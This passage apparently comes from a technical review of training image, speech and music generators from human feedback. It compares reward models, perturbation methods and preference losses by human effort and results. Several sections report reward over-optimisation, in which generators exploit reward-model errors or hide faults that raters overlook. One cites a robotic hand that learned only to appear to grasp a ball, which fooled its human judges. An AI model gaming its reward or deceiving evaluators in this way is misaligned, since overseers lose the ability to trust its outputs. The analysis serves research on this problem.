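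Early stopping requires knowing when true quality peaks, and developers can't tell this from the reward because it is still rising at that point. They therefore need regular human checks, or at least an independent automatic judge. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) objects that stopping before the collapse leaves its cause in place. That is true, but stopping at the peak may be enough for a developer who only needs a better generator.

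### Combining and repairing reward models

Averaging several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. With four models whose errors are independent and bell-shaped, the candidate with the highest average rating out of 100 has a true score of 2.24 on average, compared with 1.77 with one model. But if all four rate the rare flawed output an 8, their average is also 8.

The image experiments show the effect of such shared errors. Combining HPS with the object detector raised realism only from 0.45 to 0.48, and neither was much better than guessing at spotting faulty images. Hong and colleagues added a fault detector they had built from about 200 example images, which raised realism to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52.

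The mix in the speech experiment gave equal weight to Distill-MOS, UTMOSv2 and a check that another program could transcribe the words. Optimising for the mix kept quality at the original level, whereas optimising for UTMOSv2 alone appeared to lower it. But the researchers had left out the scores that had failed badly on their own, and Distill-MOS had done no harm by itself, so the result is better evidence for choosing scores carefully than for averaging them.

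Another option is to retrain a reward model on the outputs it scored too highly. Alavi and Williamson did this with SSL-MOS, training it to score the original clip above the altered one. The repaired predictor was more resistant to the same kind of alteration in some runs, but not to a different kind. Retraining on random alterations worked at least as well. With the repaired predictor as the reward, the noise remover's PESQ fell by only 0.03, but another measure of closeness to the clean speech fell almost as much as before. The repaired predictor also agreed less with people's ratings of unfamiliar recordings.

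Every trained version of SSL-MOS remained vulnerable to a program that used its gradient. The program succeeded on at least 84% of clips, and usually on nearly all of them. Methods that train a generator by backpropagating through the reward model risk the same problem, because the gradient that shows how to improve an output also shows how to exploit the model's errors.

### Scores relative to a group

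Many reinforcement learning methods generate a group of outputs for each prompt and replace each reward $r_i$ with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

This removes any error that affects the whole group equally, such as a reward model's tendency to overrate every picture of a castle. It also stops one very large score from dominating training. If fifteen outputs score 0 and one scores 8, the 8 becomes a relative score of 3.87.

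The output would get the same relative score of 3.87 if its raw score were 0.08. When outputs are nearly equal in quality, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies tiny errors. An output with a falsely high score also still ranks first in its group. Both speech studies used this kind of relative score, including in the run that ended in padding.

### Fresh labels

New human labels address the cause more directly, because they cover the outputs the generator now makes. A flaw that occurs once in 1,000 outputs will be nearly absent from the first dataset. Once training has made it appear in 22% of outputs, 39% of new pairs will contain it, and raters can mark it down.

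Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance into $k$ equal stages and training a new reward model for each one. The final true score rises by

$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, one stage gives a score of 3.1 and four stages give 7.3. This result is untested, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Adding stages also doesn't fix the ordinary errors that reduce $\alpha$.

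Still, labels on an improved generator's outputs may help more than the same number of extra labels on the old outputs. Aouad and colleagues' limit applies only when someone chooses the pairs before knowing anything about which outputs are good, so it doesn't cover pairs from an improved generator.

### When people are the judge

Direct feedback from people removes the reward model's errors, and it also makes random rating errors hard to exploit. A reward model that overrates an output will do so every time. A listener who clicks the wrong button probably won't repeat the mistake on the next similar vowel, so the generator can't learn to produce it. (HumanGAN can still collapse onto one vowel, but its objective causes that even with perfect listeners.)

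When raters consistently overlook a fault, training on their ratings can make it more common. Suppose 70% of a generator's pictures are good, 20% have an obvious fault and 10% have a fault that raters always overlook, so raters approve of 80%. If training removes the pictures with obvious faults and leaves the others in proportion, approval rises to 100%, with 87.5% of the pictures good and 12.5% containing a hidden fault. If the generator instead replaces obvious faults with hidden ones, approval also rises to 100%, but the share of good pictures stays at 70%.

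In at least one experiment, a system trained on human feedback learned to fool the people judging it. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained by Christiano and colleagues, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. One example doesn't show how common the problem is, and Gao and colleagues' own experiments could not measure it, because they defined the large model's score as the truth.

The goal for generated images and sound is often to look or sound good, so a fault that nobody can ever notice may not matter. The harmful faults are those that a rushed rater misses and a user later notices. For example, a rater who hears 5 seconds of a 32-second piece can't judge how it develops, so training on such ratings wouldn't reward the generator for developing it well.

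Human ratings are also less useful for training a generator that is already good. Asonitis and colleagues split the 15 listeners who had judged each pair of commercial voices into two random groups. The groups' majority choices agreed on only 53% of pairs, compared with 81% for older synthesisers. Replacing the predictor with live listeners would avoid the padding, but at this level of quality their answers would give very little guidance on how to improve the generator.

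### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Preference losses such as DPO have no separate judge, but the generator's own implicit reward can be wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the losses DPO, IPO and SLiC on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three losses showed consistent over-optimisation. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual pattern as a hump, with performance rising and then falling as the generator moves away from the reference model.

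Part of the cause is that the loss can fall even when both answers in a pair become less likely. The probability they lose then moves to answers outside the pair, possibly including some that no rater has seen. Further training on the same pairs can't correct this, because the data contain no information about whether those answers are good.

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, but the loss enforces it only through the outputs in the dataset. IPO's fixed target for the gap between two outputs has the same limitation. To find the point where further optimisation starts to make outputs worse, developers have to judge new outputs from the generator.

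## How do the methods compare in human effort and in results?

Training a generator and checking its new outputs both take human effort, and the methods use that effort differently. The table includes one example each of a reward model, a perturbation method and a preference loss, and one method that combines approaches.

| Approach | Case | Human judgements | Generator | Size of one output | Gain |
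|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | DRAGON | 2,301 ratings | music generator | 32 seconds of music | raters preferred it to the original 60.2% of the time |
| Perturbation | HumanGAN | 2,000 comparisons | vowel generator with 42 weights | 2 numbers | average naturalness rose by an unstated amount |
| Preference loss | D3PO, by Yang and colleagues | 5,000 labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384 numbers | 33.3% of hands looked normal |
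| Mixed | *HERO* | 1,152 labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16,384 numbers | normal hands rose from 11.9% to 34.2% |

These rows are not a controlled comparison, because the tasks, the measures of success and the work behind each judgement differ. A rater can spot a deformed hand at a glance but has to listen to music. The last two rows are the closest to comparable, since they share a starting generator and the prompt "1 hand". However, *HERO* copies the 33.3% from the D3PO paper instead of running D3PO again, so different people decided which hands were normal.

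The table also doesn't show how well each generator could have done with fewer judgements. The second DRAGON generator used no human ratings and did about as well with listeners as the first. For the hands, *HERO* reports that DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few example pictures, reached 28% using only the four pictures the evaluators had picked as best.

### Paying once or at every update

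A developer who trains a reward model collects most of the labels at the start. Further training then takes computing time but no more human answers. A perturbation method needs new answers at every update, because answers about small changes to one vowel are of little use once that vowel has changed. Among preference losses, DPO needs only one set of labels, while D3PO needs new ones in every round.

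If a reward model needs $L$ labels and a direct method needs $q$ answers per update, the reward model requires fewer human judgments after $L/q$ updates. With 10,000 labels and HumanGAN's 500 answers per update, that happens after 20 updates, so the labels must stay useful for longer than that to save effort. If the generator changes so much that the developer needs 10,000 new labels every 10 updates, the reward model requires twice as many judgments as asking people directly.

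Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, propose a method between these two, which asks people only when it is unsure of a score:

1. The program keeps every reward function that roughly fits the answers so far.
2. When the generator makes a new output, the program compares the scores that these functions give it, relative to a fixed baseline output.
3. If the scores nearly agree, training uses one of them and nobody has to answer anything.
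4. If they disagree, people compare the new output with the baseline several times. The program estimates the score from their answers and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

They prove that the number of human answers is at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $d$ measures how complex the possible reward functions are, and $g$ is the error in the reward that the training algorithm can tolerate. The number $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in score into a probability of preference. The number of outputs that the generator samples does not appear in the formula. If people judged every sample instead, their work would grow with the length of training, and the program would have to stop and wait for them at each step.

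The number of answers can still be large. In the paper's simplest case, every action in every situation has its own unrelated reward. The bound on human answers then grows with the square of the number of action-situation pairs, while the bound on samples grows linearly. Even for ZPG's small grid task, with 25 squares, four moves and 20 steps, the bound on answers is higher than the bound on samples. The saving depends on the reward having a simple structure, so that an answer about one output also gives information about others.

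The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the preference curve is known. If people always picked the better output, however small the difference, $\alpha$ would be zero. Wang, Liu and Jin show that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, because the answers contain no information about how much better the chosen output is.

### What 10,000 judgements buy

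The next table applies the same budget to several methods, using the settings from their experiments where possible.

| Method | Judgements needed | What 10,000 buy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with ImageReward's design | about 15 pairs per prompt | pairs for 650 prompts, then any number of scores |
| HumanGAN, 2 features | 500 per update | 20 updates |
| HumanGAN's method, 10 features | 2,500 per update | 4 updates |
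| HumanGAN's method, 16,384 features | 4.1 million per update | 0.2% of an update |
| ZPG, as tested on the grid | 1 million per update | 1% of an update |
| D3PO, hands | 1,000 per round | 10 rounds |
| D3PO, match to the prompt | 4,000 per round | 2.5 rounds |
| HERO | 512 per prompt | 19 prompts |

The figures in the perturbation rows depend almost entirely on the number of features. They are based on 100 outputs per update and enough answers that rater noise causes the same error in the gradient as in HumanGAN's experiment. The row for 16,384 features is still optimistic because it is based on a fixed perturbation size.

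Using a reward model relies crucially on the assumption that it stays accurate as the generator changes. ImageReward was only two points less accurate on held-out pairs with 1,000 training prompts than with 8,000, so a reward model trained on 650 prompts might be only a few points less accurate on similar pictures. We can't tell from this how accurate it would stay under hard optimisation, where Gao and colleagues found that more data helped.

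Counting every judgement equally also favours some methods. Fifteen pairs from one ranking take less work than fifteen separate comparisons, but they contain less independent information. HERO's labels are quick to give, but each set of 512 trains the generator on a single prompt. If raters reverse 20% of their answers at random, 10,000 comparisons provide about as much information as 3,600 correct ones.

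### Whether the reward is simpler than the generator

DPO and a reward model can learn from the same fixed comparisons, so they can require equal human effort. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares how well they use that data in a simplified case, where the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and the generator's log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. The analysis assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that both methods find the exact optimum of their objectives.

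With $n$ comparisons, the generator falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \ \text{ with a reward model}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \ \text{ with DPO}.$$

These formulas leave out constants and how well the data cover the possible outputs. Both methods also lose an amount proportional to $\beta$, because the KL penalty holds the generator near the reference model. With a reward model, the developer can remove this loss by setting $\beta$ to zero, but this doesn't work for DPO because its error has $\beta$ in the denominator. The best $\beta$ for DPO is $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a total loss of the same order.

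The result then depends on whether the reward or the generator has fewer dimensions. Suppose the reward has 10, the generator has 1,000, and there are 10,000 comparisons. On a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, the formulas give 0.03 for the reward model and 0.32 for DPO. DPO would need a million comparisons to reach 0.03. The proof for DPO also assumes that the generator's features can express the true reward. Apart from redundant features, the reward therefore can't be more complex than the generator, so in this setting DPO can at best match the reward model.

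If $\beta$ is fixed and both dimensions equal $d$, DPO's error becomes the smaller one once $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$, or $4d$ for $\beta = 0.5$. Nika and colleagues note that large language models usually have far more dimensions than there are comparisons, which favours the reward model.

DPO has an advantage if the reward model cannot represent what people want. Suppose the closest available reward function is wrong by up to 0.05 for some outputs. The bound for the reward model then includes a constant 0.1 that more data can't remove. DPO's corresponding term can shrink if the developer lowers $\beta$ as the dataset grows, provided the generator can stay close to the ideal one. That becomes harder as $\beta$ falls, because the ideal generator concentrates on fewer outputs.

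*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) also finds that a reward model, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on which model is misspecified. Online DPO can outperform the other two when the reward and generator classes have the same structure and both are misspecified.

They also describe a separate effect that appears when data are limited. In an example with a *sparse* reward, which depends on only a few of many possible features, learning a reward model takes significantly fewer samples than DPO. This fits the result for low-dimensional rewards, but the example shows only that such cases exist, and it's unclear how common they are.

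It's hard to say which case applies to pictures or voices. A function that checks whether a hand has five fingers seems much simpler than one that draws the hand, which favours a reward model. But reward models for images can have billions of weights, so the number of weights isn't a reliable guide to the complexity of either function.

### Comparisons with real raters

At least five studies directly compare methods from different families, and three of them used a computer instead of human raters for the comparison. Yang and colleagues used computed scores to test D3PO against DDPO and DPOK, Zhang and Ying used simulated raters to test ZPG, and Ueda and colleagues used a network trained on listeners' answers to compare HumanDiffusion with HumanGAN.

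The other two comparisons involved real people. One compared HERO and D3PO on pictures of hands and included a copied figure. In the other, D3PO's test of how well pictures match their prompts, five evaluators clearly preferred D3PO to training weighted by a reward model's scores.

Yang and colleagues also scored the pictures from that test automatically, and the results show the risk of relying on automatic scores. D3PO ranked first on ImageReward and the reward-weighted method second, as they did with people. But a generator fine-tuned on the preferred images scored higher than the original on ImageReward (0.08 against 0.04) and on the other two automatic measures, even though people chose its pictures less often (11% of the time, against 14.7% for the original's).

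Nobody appears to have compared a reward model, a perturbation method and a preference loss using the same raters, task and number of human answers. Comparisons within one family of methods, such as Diffusion-KTO against Diffusion-DPO, are easier to find.

### HL-StarGAN and its listeners

Mixed methods use a learned predictor but keep collecting human judgements during training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Face-Masked Speech Enhancement*, applied this idea to speech recorded through a face mask, which muffles the high frequencies. Their system, HL-StarGAN, has a generator with 9.37 million weights that turns masked speech into speech that sounds unmasked. Training has three phases:

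1. The generator learns without ratings, from recordings of people speaking with and without masks. Another network learns to tell real recordings from generated ones, and a classifier identifies the type of mask.
2. Listeners rate masked speech and the generator's improved versions from 1 to 5. A predictor called MaskQSS learns to reproduce their average scores.
3. The generator trains further, now also trying to bring MaskQSS's score up to 5.

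The second and third phases then repeat, so the predictor learns from new ratings of what the generator currently produces.

In the listening test, 15 people rated 120 clips recorded with a mask, improved versions of those 120 clips, and 40 clips recorded without a mask. If everyone rated every clip, that makes 4,200 ratings, so a budget of 10,000 ratings would cover two such tests. The table averages the results over three types of mask. Training did not use DNSMOS, a speech quality predictor.

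| Speech | Listeners | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded through a mask | 3.47 | 3.41 |
| Improved, without a predictor | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| Improved, with an older predictor (InQSS) | – | 3.62 |
| Improved, with MaskQSS | – | 3.77 |
| Recorded without a mask | 3.93 | – |

Listeners rated only the generator from the first phase, so the gain from the human ratings was measured only with computed scores. The comparison with InQSS is still useful, because it changed only the predictor. InQSS's scores had almost no correlation with listeners' scores for this kind of speech (0.03), and using it gave the same DNSMOS score as using no predictor. MaskQSS had a correlation of 0.91 and raised DNSMOS by 0.14. Training the predictor on ratings of this kind of speech apparently matters. However, the researchers measured MaskQSS's correlation on masked and unmasked recordings, not on the generator's output,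 which MaskQSS has to score during training.

The target of 5 is also questionable. Listeners gave unmasked speech only 3.93, and the generator had already reached 3.81 before MaskQSS was used. Pushing the predicted score far above that of real speech risks over-optimisation. The researchers write that they kept updating MaskQSS in the third phase, but they don't say which scores they trained it on. If it was also trained to output 5, it would give the same speech higher scores. New listener ratings could correct this in the next round, but the paper gives no separate results for later rounds, so it doesn't show how much repeating them helps.

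### HERO and a single prompt

HERO asks less of each rater, who sorts 64 or 128 pictures for one prompt in every round. Its small network learns to represent pictures so that the good ones lie close to the best one and the bad ones lie further away. If $S$ is the similarity between two pictures in this representation, the loss for one good and one bad picture is

$$\max\{\,S(\text{best},\text{bad}) - S(\text{best},\text{good}) + 0.5,\ 0\,\}.$$

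The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would push the good pictures away from the best one. If the good picture has a similarity of 0.6 to the best one and the bad picture has 0.3, the loss is 0.2. Training widens this gap until it reaches 0.5. Each picture's similarity to the best one then becomes its reward in the DDPO update.

Half the pictures in the next batch start from noise close to that of the best picture, and the other half from noise close to that of the good ones, rather than from ordinary random noise. This combines training the weights with searching for better inputs, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion.

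Three evaluators each trained a generator on four prompts, with 512 labels per prompt. The table gives the average share of pictures that met the prompt's requirements.

| Prompt | Original | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 45% | 75% |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 41% | 28% | 85% | 91% |
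| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | 92% | 99.5% |

HERO came first on every prompt, but methods that needed less human effort were nearly as good on two of them. For the mountains, having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt reached 94% without any labels. The evaluators who trained the generators also judged the results, so they may have favoured pictures that suited their own idea of success.

An experiment on the narcissus prompt tested the small network by using a plain reward of 1 for a good picture and 0 for a bad one. Success still rose from 40% to 78%, compared with 91% for the full method, so most of the gain didn't need the learned representation. Some of it may not have needed new weights either, because the final pictures started from noise near that of pictures people had already approved, which by itself should produce similar pictures.

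A generator can apply what it learns from one prompt to others. Two evaluators trained it to draw green or snowy mountains, and their preferences also appeared in pictures of a hiker on a hill. Training it to avoid nudity on one suggestive prompt raised the share of safe pictures on 14 other prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%. In both cases, the test prompts were closely related to the training prompts, and the generator used the saved noise as well as the new weights.

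### Choosing a method

The number of adjustable dimensions can by itself rule out a method. A developer can estimate a gradient from a few thousand answers when there are two features, or perhaps ten, but this isn't practical with thousands. The developer then needs either a few directions that people can notice or a method that computes the gradient by backpropagation. Reward models and preference losses both use backpropagation, although a preference loss also needs a generator whose probabilities the program can calculate or approximate.

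Perturbation methods, D3PO and HERO need raters to be available throughout training, because it can't continue until they answer. These methods suit a user at a screen better than a crowdsourcing job that takes days. If ratings arrive in large batches, a reward model or DPO wastes less time. DPO is the simpler of the two when the comparisons already exist and the developer wants to train one generator. A reward model is worth the extra stage if several generators will use it, or if quality seems easier to recognise than to produce.

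A few hundred labels may be enough for one user with one request, and there is no need to decide whose taste should count. Each new request adds to the labeling work. After about 270 prompts at 512 labels each, HERO would have used as many labels as ImageReward has pairs, unless training on one prompt carried over to others. ImageReward can score pictures for prompts that were not in its training data, so a service with thousands of users would normally do better with a shared reward model. The service would then have to either accept that pooled ratings can hide a minority's preferences or train separate models for different groups.

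When a generator changes rapidly, old labels become less useful, whether they are in a reward model or a DPO dataset. Asking people to rate its current outputs avoids this but takes more human effort at every step. Updating the predictor with new ratings between rounds, as HL-StarGAN does, is a reasonable compromise if each set of ratings stays useful for many generator updates. The developer can check this by having people rate a small sample of new outputs, and collect a full set of labels only when the predictor's scores no longer match those ratings.
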